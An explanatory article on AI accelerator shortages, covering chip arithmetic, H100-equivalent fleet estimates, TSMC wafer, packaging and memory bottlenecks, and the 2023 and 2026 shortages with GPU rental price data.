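# AI chip shortages, early orders and the scale of frontier model training

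## AI chips, training runs and what counts as a shortage

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Developers train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips at once, and since 2023 buyers have often wanted more of them than the makers could supply. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, first used in video games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia sells the most, and its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to late October 2026, a little over twice as much as a year earlier.

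### What the chip does

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called parameters, in large grids called matrices. Running the network mostly means multiplying these grids by other grids that represent the input. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about two billion operations, because each of the million results is a sum of a thousand products. Most of these operations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. Engineers call one operation on decimal numbers a FLOP (floating-point operation) and rate chips by how many they can do per second (FLOP/s).

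The H100, which NVIDIA (2022) announced in March 2022, has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, it would multiply the two grids in two millionths of a second. Most of the speed comes from its 528 Tensor Cores, small units that multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results.

The chip reaches its peak speed only when numbers arrive from memory in time, and often they don't. The processor has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, stacked memory that can deliver about 3 trillion bytes a second, or 1.5 trillion 16-bit numbers. Dividing the peak arithmetic rate by this delivery rate shows that the chip has to use each number it fetches in nearly 700 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy.

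The H100 became the industry's standard partly through its design and partly through luck. It was about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, on 16-bit numbers. It could also work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed again but gives less precision, so Nvidia added a system that switches between the two formats to protect accuracy. Nvidia designed that system for the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and advertised training up to nine times faster than on the A100, though this was the company's best case and relied on preliminary figures.

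Nvidia released the H100, then the fastest chip for language models, at a lucky time. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported in September 2022 that the chip was in full production and that the first systems would ship in October. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, which made every large technology company want to build a similar product. Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but people still count computing capacity in H100s.

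### From one chip to a cluster

No single chip can train a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up two trillion bytes. Holding it requires 25 H100s, and training needs several times that memory for intermediate results. Developers therefore join chips into a cluster. Eight H100s go into one server. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* described Nvidia's plan for its Eos supercomputer, with 32 servers in a block and 18 blocks in the machine, for a total of 4,608 GPUs. A year later, in March 2023, Nvidia reported that Amazon's cloud business would offer clusters of up to 20,000 H100s.

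The connections matter because the chips in a training run have to stay synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. Each group calculates changes to the parameters, and all the groups average their changes before any of them starts the next step. A slow link or a broken server can therefore delay all the other chips. For the same reason, a developer that can rent 500 chips in each of 40 places does not have the equivalent of a 20,000-chip cluster.

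### Training, inference and research

"Compute" is the trade's word for computing capacity, or for the amount of calculation done with it. The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP spent on training it. It is an amount, like a distance, whereas FLOP/s is a speed. It grows with the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the run achieves (its utilisation). A leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

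Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, which also takes a great deal of compute. Demand for inference peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs day and night.

The training run that produces a named model is only the last step in its development. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, note that developers also run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. A simple split between training and inference can miss this earlier work, so this section distinguishes research compute, which includes that work and the final run, from the compute that serves users.

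The split between the two changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split at roughly half and half in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. A company short of chips can give more to one use only by taking them from the other.

### The H100-equivalent

Fleets now mix several makes and generations of chip, so a plain count of chips says little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second, and multiplies by the number of chips:

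H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

One GB200, a Blackwell chip, equals about 2.5 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 chip equals about 0.66. A fleet of one million H100e could therefore consist of about 400,000 GB200s or 1.5 million Trainium2s. Epoch AI estimates that such a fleet could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

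H100e compares chips by their rated speed, leaving out memory, networking and software. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 and the same memory counts as two H100e, but memory is often the limit when a chatbot writes text, so the gain there would be far smaller. In its launch figures, Nvidia claimed that a better network between servers could in some cases triple the performance of the same H100s, which would not change the H100e count. Programmers have also spent years tuning code for Nvidia's chips through its CUDA system, and moving that work to a TPU or a Trainium takes time that speed ratings don't include. H100e is therefore useful for comparing the rough size of fleets, but unreliable for judging a gap of 10 or 20 per cent between two companies that use different chips.

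### What a shortage is

In economics, a shortage exists when buyers want more than the seller can supply at the price the seller charges. That is the useful meaning for chips, though people also call almost anything a shortage when it is hard to get or costs too much. Macmillan's *Why Does the Market Price Rise*, a passage from an economics textbook, gives an example from natural gas. At a price of $2.75, buyers want 11.5 trillion units and producers offer 9.1 trillion, so the shortage is 2.4 trillion units. Buyers then bid the price up, and at $3 the shortage is gone.

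With AI chips, that last step has often come late or only in part. A seller may keep its price below what buyers would pay, for instance to stay on good terms with customers it will need in later years. Who gets the chips then depends on a queue, an earlier contract or the seller's choice, rather than on price.

The H100 market of 2023 fits the definition of a shortage. Quartz reported that summer that the chips cost about $40,000 each and that server makers had waited more than six months for their latest orders. Elon Musk told investors that Nvidia had "been kind enough" to give priority to some of Tesla's orders, which suggests that being willing to pay was not enough to get chips promptly.

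The sign of a shortage is that buyers who accept the price still have to wait. The H100's $40,000 price doesn't by itself prove there was one. If everyone willing to pay it had received chips within a week, the H100 would have been expensive but not scarce. Many start-ups would still have gone without, but only for lack of money, and a richer backer would have solved that.

High prices and rationing can also occur together, because compute changes hands several times on its way to a user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, the textbook response to a shortage. Companies closer to the user rationed instead. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy,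 told Scientific American that AI companies would for now rather limit everyone's use than raise prices.

Microsoft executives told Business Insider in July 2026 that a compute shortage had led the company to serve its own Copilot assistant before customers of Azure, its cloud business, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

That was a shortage of compute, which can occur even when there are enough chips. Chips need buildings with electricity and cooling, and a data centre draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already said on a podcast that the company might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reported. In August 2026, eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) again identified the constraint as a lack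 of data-centre space with power.

In practice, chips are the limit if one more chip would be put to use immediately, rather than stored in a warehouse for lack of power or space. The Azure customer notices no difference between these shortages, but a new chip factory helps only when chips are the limit, and a new power station helps only when power is.

### Owning, renting and using chips

The companies that buy the most chips are not always the ones that use the most for advanced AI. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers rent chips to other companies, supply their own AI laboratories, and run products such as search and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from hyperscalers and neoclouds, which are newer companies, such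 as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show how far ownership and use can part. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100e | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | A share of Google's roughly 5 million |
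| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mainly a share of Meta's roughly 2.3 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its laboratory, DeepMind, may have had less available than OpenAI, which owned almost none. The ranges for the two laboratories overlap so much that it is unclear which ranked first. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain in the table because Epoch AI had to estimate how much of each parent company's compute goes to its laboratory. Epoch AI notes that Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems.

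Epoch AI also concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. This conclusion depends on how long chips take to come into use after they are sold. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and the five medians in the table add up to 38 per cent of that total. If it is six months, 12 million were running and the share is just over half.

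A company can even rent its chips to a rival. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor. Anthropic decides what runs on the hardware, though SpaceXAI's parent still owns it.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and it is debatable whose compute that is. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI probably could not switch those chips to research. Whether a company could make that switch seems the right test when the question is who can train a large model.

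### From factory to finished model

A handful of factories determine how many AI chips are made each year. When orders exceed supply, the seller decides how many chips each customer gets, called its allocation, and customers who ordered early or signed long contracts tend to fare better. The buyer, often a cloud company, installs the chips and rents many of them to others. The AI developer that uses them divides them between research and serving users, assembles a cluster for a training run, and tests the finished model before releasing it.

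Nearly a year can pass between ordering chips and having a trained model. Server makers reported a six-month wait in 2023, CoreWeave needed three months for installation in early 2025 (it later cut this to weeks), and a training run can take two or three months.

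## How AI chips are made and which steps limit output

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The usual version of Nvidia's H100 has seven: a processor, five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a blank piece that keeps the package rigid (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs, makes the processor and joins the pieces together. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A package with one piece missing is useless, so the scarcest input limits the number of finished chips.

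### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC prints circuits on it layer by layer with machines that project patterns of light, then cuts the disc into separate processors, called dies. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area the machines can print in one exposure (26 by 33 millimetres). A wafer has enough area for 86 such dies but yields fewer working ones, because rectangles don't fill a circle and some dies are faulty.

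Chipmakers label each generation of this process in nanometres, and a smaller number means newer and denser circuits. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 use TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

Memory makers stack eight or more memory dies on top of a controller and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. Each stack can exchange 1,024 bits at a time with the processor, 16 times as many as an ordinary memory module. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires so close together, and the wires between the stack and the processor have to be only millimetres long to save power.

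Advanced packaging provides these connections. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC mounts the interposer on a base that plugs into a circuit board. In 2023, nearly every leading data-centre GPU used CoWoS, and Patel and colleagues identified it as the main bottleneck, followed closely by memory.

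After testing, the chips go to server makers. A data-centre operator then installs the finished servers, connects them and checks that they work together.

### A dated example

Epoch AI estimates that a chip uses TSMC's wafer capacity about 16 weeks before it ships and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins.

The dates below are for a chip that ships on 1 June 2026. They assume that the server takes four weeks to build and deliver, then three weeks to install in the fast case or three months in the slow case, roughly CoreWeave's range in 2025.

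| Step | Date in 2026 | Weeks elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the processor | 9 February | 0 |
| TSMC packages it with memory | 6 April | 8 |
| The finished chip ships | 1 June | 16 |
| The server reaches the data centre | 29 June | 20 |
| The server is working, fast case | 20 July | 23 |
| The server is working, slow case | 28 September | 33 |

A wafer started in February therefore adds computing capacity in July at the earliest, and only if every part is ready when needed. In 2023, server makers reported waiting more than six months for chips that take about four months to make, so their orders spent at least two of those months in a queue.

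Unfinished chips can also wait inside the factory. In 2023, Nvidia ordered H100 processors well before TSMC could package them, and TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers until packaging lines were available.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

The stored wafers suggest that processor supply did not limit output in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes).

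Each share is the four designers' use divided by the world's supply. To estimate use, Epoch AI started with the number of chips each company sold, which it had estimated mostly from revenue and likely prices. It added parts and chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then calculated how many wafers and how much memory these required, using the size of each die, the number that fit on a wafer, the fraction that fail and the memory in each package.

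The supply figures came from three different places:

- **Processor wafers:** Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- **Memory:** it used Micron's public estimates of the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, which gave about $31.6 billion for the period.
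- **Packaging:** TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity, so Epoch AI took year-end figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which cover the chip industry, and drew a straight line between them. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

A chip sold in 2025 used wafer capacity about 16 weeks earlier, so Epoch AI counted processor wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. For memory and packaging, it shifted the period by 8 weeks. It ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain input and reported the median result.

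AI chips used about 400,000 processor wafers, or 12 per cent of the total, and about 540,000 packaging wafers, or 90 per cent of packaging capacity. Packaging took more wafers because each interposer has to be large enough to hold the processor and all its memory, so fewer fit on a wafer.

The argument that packaging and memory limited output is based on what the four designers would have needed to double their production. Doing so would have required almost twice the packaging capacity that existed. It would also have raised their share of processor wafers from 12 to 24 per cent, but TSMC could in principle have supplied the extra wafers by making fewer phone and PC processors. In packaging and memory, there was no similar group of other customers from whom capacity could have been taken.

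The packaging result is the strongest of the three because it compares use with capacity and shows that the lines were nearly full. However, it depends on the analysts' capacity estimates. If TSMC had 20 per cent more capacity than they estimated, the share of capacity in use would fall from 90 to 75 per cent, leaving room for many more chips.

The memory result is weaker evidence of a shortage. Micron's figures measure the size of the market in dollars, not how much the factories could have made. Almost no one except AI chip designers buys high-bandwidth memory, so their share would be near 100 per cent even in a glut. That share does show that they had no other large buyers to outbid.

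Several inputs to the calculation are also guesses, including chip prices, failure rates and what companies count as stock. Epoch AI left out stock held by Google and Amazon, so it probably understated their use. But a mistake in the number of chips would raise or lower all three shares together. A figure specific to wafers would have to be wrong by a factor of about seven to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

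A more serious problem is that the 12 per cent figure combines 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers. A designer of a 3-nanometre chip can't use spare 5-nanometre wafers. This mattered little when most AI chips used the older 5-nanometre process, but it matters more now.

### Packaging capacity since 2023

TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

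TSMC has described packaging capacity as tight in 2026 but has not given a number. If it added as much monthly capacity in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would end the year at a little over 100,000 wafers a month. This is only an extrapolation, and TSMC had reason to expand faster.

Packaging could grow this fast partly because TSMC had a building ready. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant with enough clean-room space (factory floor with filtered air) for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging methods, though the plant still lacked most of its machines. TSMC could also reuse some equipment from phone-chip packaging. Packaging also costs less to expand than wafer production. TSMC spends 70 to 80 per cent of its capital budget on advanced processes, and only 10 to 20 per cent on packaging, testing and a few other items combined.

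However, wafer counts overstate the growth in finished chips because packages are getting larger. In 2023 the largest interposers, for AMD's MI300, covered about 3.5 times the area of a single exposure, so at most 23 would fit on a wafer. By October 2026 TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area of a single exposure and developing ones 9 and 14 times that area, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of TSMC's investor call. A wafer holds at most 16 packages at five times the area and at most five at 14 times. Each larger package does more computing, which partly makes up for the smaller number.

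### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Building more factories is a slow way to meet demand for chips. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, as TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A company whose fab reached full output in 2026 therefore decided to build it between 2021 and 2023, a period mostly before anyone had seen the demand that followed ChatGPT.

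TSMC spent $29.8 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year, and by July it had raised this to $60 to $64 billion, partly because its suppliers had raised their prices. Most of the cost of a fab is the building and the machines, which TSMC has to pay for whether or not it uses them.

On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), an analyst asked whether AI demand was real. Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it", and said careless investment would be a "big disaster" for the company. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies how they used the chips and whether they could afford them.

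Idle machines reduce a chipmaker's profits, and a factory built only for AI customers would have no other buyers if those customers left. Lennart Heim, a computing-policy researcher, told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and it wasn't 80 per cent utilised. Taken literally, that is too strong, because TSMC survived comfortably in 2023, when PC and phone sales slumped and its 5-nanometre lines ran below 70 per cent of capacity.

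TSMC also can't simply build what its customers ask for. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believed each customer's forecast, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." This can happen when several cloud companies each plan to win the same business. Each company may be sincere, but TSMC would build too much if it met all their forecasts.

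TSMC bears most of the losses if it builds too much capacity, but much of the harm from building too little falls on its customers, who have few other suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which a single firm with a 90 per cent share would contribute on its own. High-bandwidth memory, with three suppliers, scores 4,174, about the same as a market split between two and a half equal firms.

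Despite this position, TSMC charges less than buyers would pay. Wei told investors in July that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold but that his customers could not survive it. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports a much smaller expected increase. Buyers therefore have to queue for wafers, as they do for finished chips.

TSMC has become less cautious about expanding. The company said in October 2026 that its capacity used to grow by about 5 to 9 per cent a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same investor call. The company now has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest, to more than double in 2027. Competition may be part of the reason, since Elon Musk's companies have started a chip-factory project called Terafab and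 Intel is offering its own form of advanced packaging.

### What limited output in 2026

The largest change from 2025 was a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a planned level, but in April 2026 it announced that it would equip three more fabs for 3-nanometre chips, citing AI demand. By October it had added a fourth. None of the four could add to output in 2026. The first, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, was due to start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and the other two, in Tainan and Japan, in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC converted 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production and tried to get more wafers out of its existing lines.

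TechNode put 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about two million a year, and reported that this still fell short of demand. The four designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025, which would be a fifth of that annual capacity if all of them had been 3-nanometre. Phone processors and the CPUs that run alongside AI chips in data centres also use the 3-nanometre process. Memory stacks now add to the demand, because TSMC makes some of their controller dies on 3-nanometre lines.

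In July an analyst suggested to Wei that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 per cent more than TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a figure but called it "a very big gap".

Packaging also remained short. "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," Wei said on the same call. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging, since TSMC could sell more wafers if someone else packaged them. This is fairly good evidence of a shortage, because a company has little reason to praise a competitor unless it can't do the work itself. Wei also said that chip testers, the machines that check finished chips, were scarce, and that TSMC moved money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appeared.

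In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes and its packaging remained in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple still taking most of the capacity. In October, TSMC described "some shortages" in packaging and testing, according to a one-line Chinese news item, 东方财富网's *台积电表示在后端环节存在一些短缺* (2026). That is milder than what Wei said in July, but one phrase is not enough to show that packaging had eased.

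Memory is harder to rank as a limit on output. High-bandwidth memory consists of the same kind of dies as the memory in phones and laptops, so makers can produce more of it by producing less memory for those devices. Heim told Scientific American that there wasn't enough memory, that a lot of it would go to AI chips, and that smartphones would cost more as a result. He added that companies wanted to make more memory but lacked the clean-room space.

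Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68 per cent. Margins that high are a sign of severe scarcity, but they don't prove that memory was scarcer than wafers, because TSMC had chosen to hold its prices down and its margin therefore understated demand for its wafers.

The rival explanation is that electricity and finished buildings, rather than chips, are the main limit. If so, extra chips would sit in warehouses, as Microsoft's chief executive had feared. Power equipment is hard to get. Makers of gas turbines, which many data centres need for electricity, had a decade of flat sales and were no readier than TSMC for a sudden jump in orders. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that in early June Wei listed power among the bottlenecks, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream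 suppliers.

TSMC has tried to check whether a shortage of power would leave its chips unused. In July Wei said the company was following the progress of AI data centres, down to their locations and racks. By October it had sent teams to look at construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC also said demand exceeded supply even after it allowed for power, construction and customers' finances.

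TSMC has an interest in telling investors that its chips will be used, and a cloud company that is short of power may keep ordering chips to keep its place in the queue. Full order books are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the chips will be used. Still, TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built fabs for chips that nobody could power, so it has good reason to find out whether customers can use them. Microsoft's trouble is also compatible with TSMC's findings, because one company can be short of powered buildings while the industry as a whole has room for more chips.

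Packaging and memory were still in short supply in 2026, and wafers had become scarce too. A lack of power also held back particular companies and sites. Which shortage mattered most depended on the chip. Google's 3-nanometre TPU was more exposed to the wafer shortage than Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses the older process. However, TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre machines also tightened supply of that older process somewhat.

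TSMC's Wei said at a news conference in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Four months later, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reported. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports Wei saying that customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would grow or shrink in the longer run.

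## The shortages of 2023 and 2026, and the easing between them

AI chips have been scarce twice since OpenAI launched ChatGPT, first from early 2023 until about the start of 2024, and again from early 2026. In between, waits shortened, rental prices fell and some companies resold chips they had struggled to buy. In November 2026 rental prices began to fall again, and people in the industry disagree about why.

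Lead time, the wait between ordering hardware and being able to use it, is the most direct measure of a shortage. But suppliers rarely publish lead times, so most figures come from individual buyers and sellers. The hourly rent for a chip is easier to track, though it depends heavily on the rental terms.

### Spot and contract rents

A customer who rents on demand pays a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot prices move with the market, and the provider can usually take the chips back at short notice. A contract fixes the price and number of chips for months or years.

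Most of the money is in rental contracts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an April report by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. AI laboratories dominate the longest contracts, which run four or five years and often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (a late Blackwell model) at a time. Smaller companies tend to sign for one to three years. Large buyers also sign one-year contracts when they run short of chips, so SemiAnalysis regards the price of a one-year rental as the most sensitive sign of scarcity.

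On-demand prices are a poor guide to shortages because providers seldom change them. When demand rises, the chips sell out at the old price, and the provider may not raise it for months.

Renters usually pay less per hour if they commit for longer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026), an investment newsletter, compared what builders earn from each megawatt of AI data centre. Commitments of a few months brought in about $40 million a year, and five-year contracts $9.7 to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 480 GB300s per megawatt, so this is roughly $9.50 per chip per hour for the short commitments and $2.30 to $4.45 for the long ones. The conversion is crude, since the contracts cover different chips and some measure power differently. Some of the gap may also come from signing dates, because a five-year contract signed before a price rise keeps the old rent.

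A long commitment doesn't always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some businesses were so worried about supply that they paid more than the current on-demand rate to secure chips for later. The report covered a forward curve, a set of expected future rents, from the start-up Silicon Data.

### The rush for H100s in 2023

Chip designers probably reserve factory capacity a year or more ahead, so Nvidia and TSMC had planned the supply for early 2023 before ChatGPT showed how many companies would want to build a chatbot.

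Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than quadrupled in three quarters, and buyers still couldn't get enough chips. The company reported $4.28 billion for February to April 2023, $10.32 billion for May to July, $14.51 billion for August to October and $18.40 billion for November to January. These figures include networking equipment and other processors, and they count only what Nvidia delivered.

*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a blog post from August 2023, is the best-known attempt to measure what buyers wanted. It drew on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders, most of them anonymous. Customers looking for hundreds or thousands of H100s found that Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out and that Amazon's was close. One source compared Microsoft employees queuing for GPUs to people queuing for a university mainframe in the 1970s. A start-up that ordered 5,000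 chips could expect some after four or five months and the rest after about six.

Pascal then added up how many H100s the main buyers might want:

| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, an AI start-up | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or 100,000 or more |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle clouds | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other private clouds | 100,000 together |
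| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character | 10,000 each |

Pascal's total was about 432,000 chips, worth $15 billion at $35,000 each. The post spread through Silicon Valley after Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI, shared it, and VentureBeat repeated the total along with "maybe 25k" for Meta. But with 25,000 for Meta, the list adds up to only 357,000. The 432,000 total includes the 100,000 that Pascal had heard was Meta's real figure.

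Pascal called the numbers "total ballparks and guessing" and warned of double counting. OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google, so the same H100 could be counted as both a cloud provider's purchase and its customer's. If OpenAI, Inflection and the four smaller developers planned to rent all their chips from cloud providers on the list, the total falls by 112,000, to 320,000 with the high figure for Meta or 245,000 with the low one.

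Pascal's summary described excess demand of a few hundred thousand H100s, but the list's total includes all the chips buyers might want, even those they already had or would soon receive. Pascal thought Google's cloud already had about 25,000 H100s and that CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000. An estimate of the shortage should subtract such chips. The list also left out Chinese companies and banks, which makes its total understate demand.

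The tally is still useful as a rough estimate of demand. At $15 billion, it was about three and a half times Nvidia's data-centre revenue for February to April, the latest quarter for which Pascal had figures. Pascal reasonably concluded that the shortage might take a while to clear. Nvidia then took in about $15 billion in the quarter from August to October, but the shortage continued. Demand must therefore have been larger than the tally or have kept growing.

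Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, gave VentureBeat a different account. He said Nvidia was "building plenty" of GPUs and that the real trouble was small components on the boards. He also said that cloud providers had already promised much of their supply to other customers, and he expected people to realise eventually that "somebody did bad planning". Boyle had an obvious interest in saying this, and small components were not the only constraint, because TSMC was also short of packaging capacity at the time. But he was right that advance sales left late buyers with little. CoreWeave expected $500 million of revenue in 2023, up from $30 million the year before, and customers had already signed for nearly $2 billion in 2024.

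### Orders placed out of fear

The shortage itself created some of the demand in 2023. Pascal reported that companies worried about future supply were ordering chips before they needed them. An executive at a private cloud described a cycle in which companies hoarded GPUs because scarcity made a stock of them look like protection against competitors, and the hoarding made GPUs scarcer.

Suppose ten companies each need 1,000 chips this year and 1,000 next year, and the supplier can make 10,000 a year. If each company orders only what it needs that year, the supplier can fill every order. But suppose each company hears that chips may run out and orders both years' supply at once. The supplier then has orders for 20,000 chips and can fill only half of them in the first year, so the wait doubles from one year to two. The companies' early orders have caused the shortage they feared, even though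 none of them needs more chips than before.

Buyers can also order more chips than they will ever use. A company that expects to receive half its order has a reason to double it. These extra orders disappear once supply improves, whereas early orders are for chips that someone will eventually want. In both cases the order book exaggerates current need. TSMC's chief executive described this problem when he said he could believe each customer's forecast but not the total.

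Deposits and binding contracts limit over-ordering, since few companies can pay for twice the chips they need. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 2023 demand was precautionary, because they don't know what companies would have ordered without a shortage. The best evidence came later, when some companies started selling some of what they had bought.

### The easing of 2024

By February 2024, the lead time for an H100 had fallen to three or four months from a peak of eight to eleven, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024), which relayed a report by Tom's Hardware. That peak is longer than the six months Pascal and the server makers had described, perhaps because it reflects the worst cases.

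Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip takes about four months to make, and Pascal had heard that an H100 takes about six. A customer who ordered in February was therefore probably getting a chip already in production, and most of the queue had gone.

Companies that had bought large numbers of H100s began reselling them, which TrendForce attributed to easier supply and the cost of maintaining the hardware. Amazon's cloud had also started renting GPUs for short periods, so a company that needed chips for a few weeks no longer had to own them. The resales are consistent with precautionary buying, since a company that keeps chips for fear of not getting more has less reason to keep them once they are easy to find. But some companies may have sold theirs because their AI products failed.

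TrendForce added that demand still exceeded supply and that this was keeping H100 prices from falling much. But rents fell considerably over the rest of the year. SemiAnalysis has tracked them since 2023, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rents in dollars per hour. The index combines prices from many clouds and marketplaces, and the ranges cover the middle half of rents.

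| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
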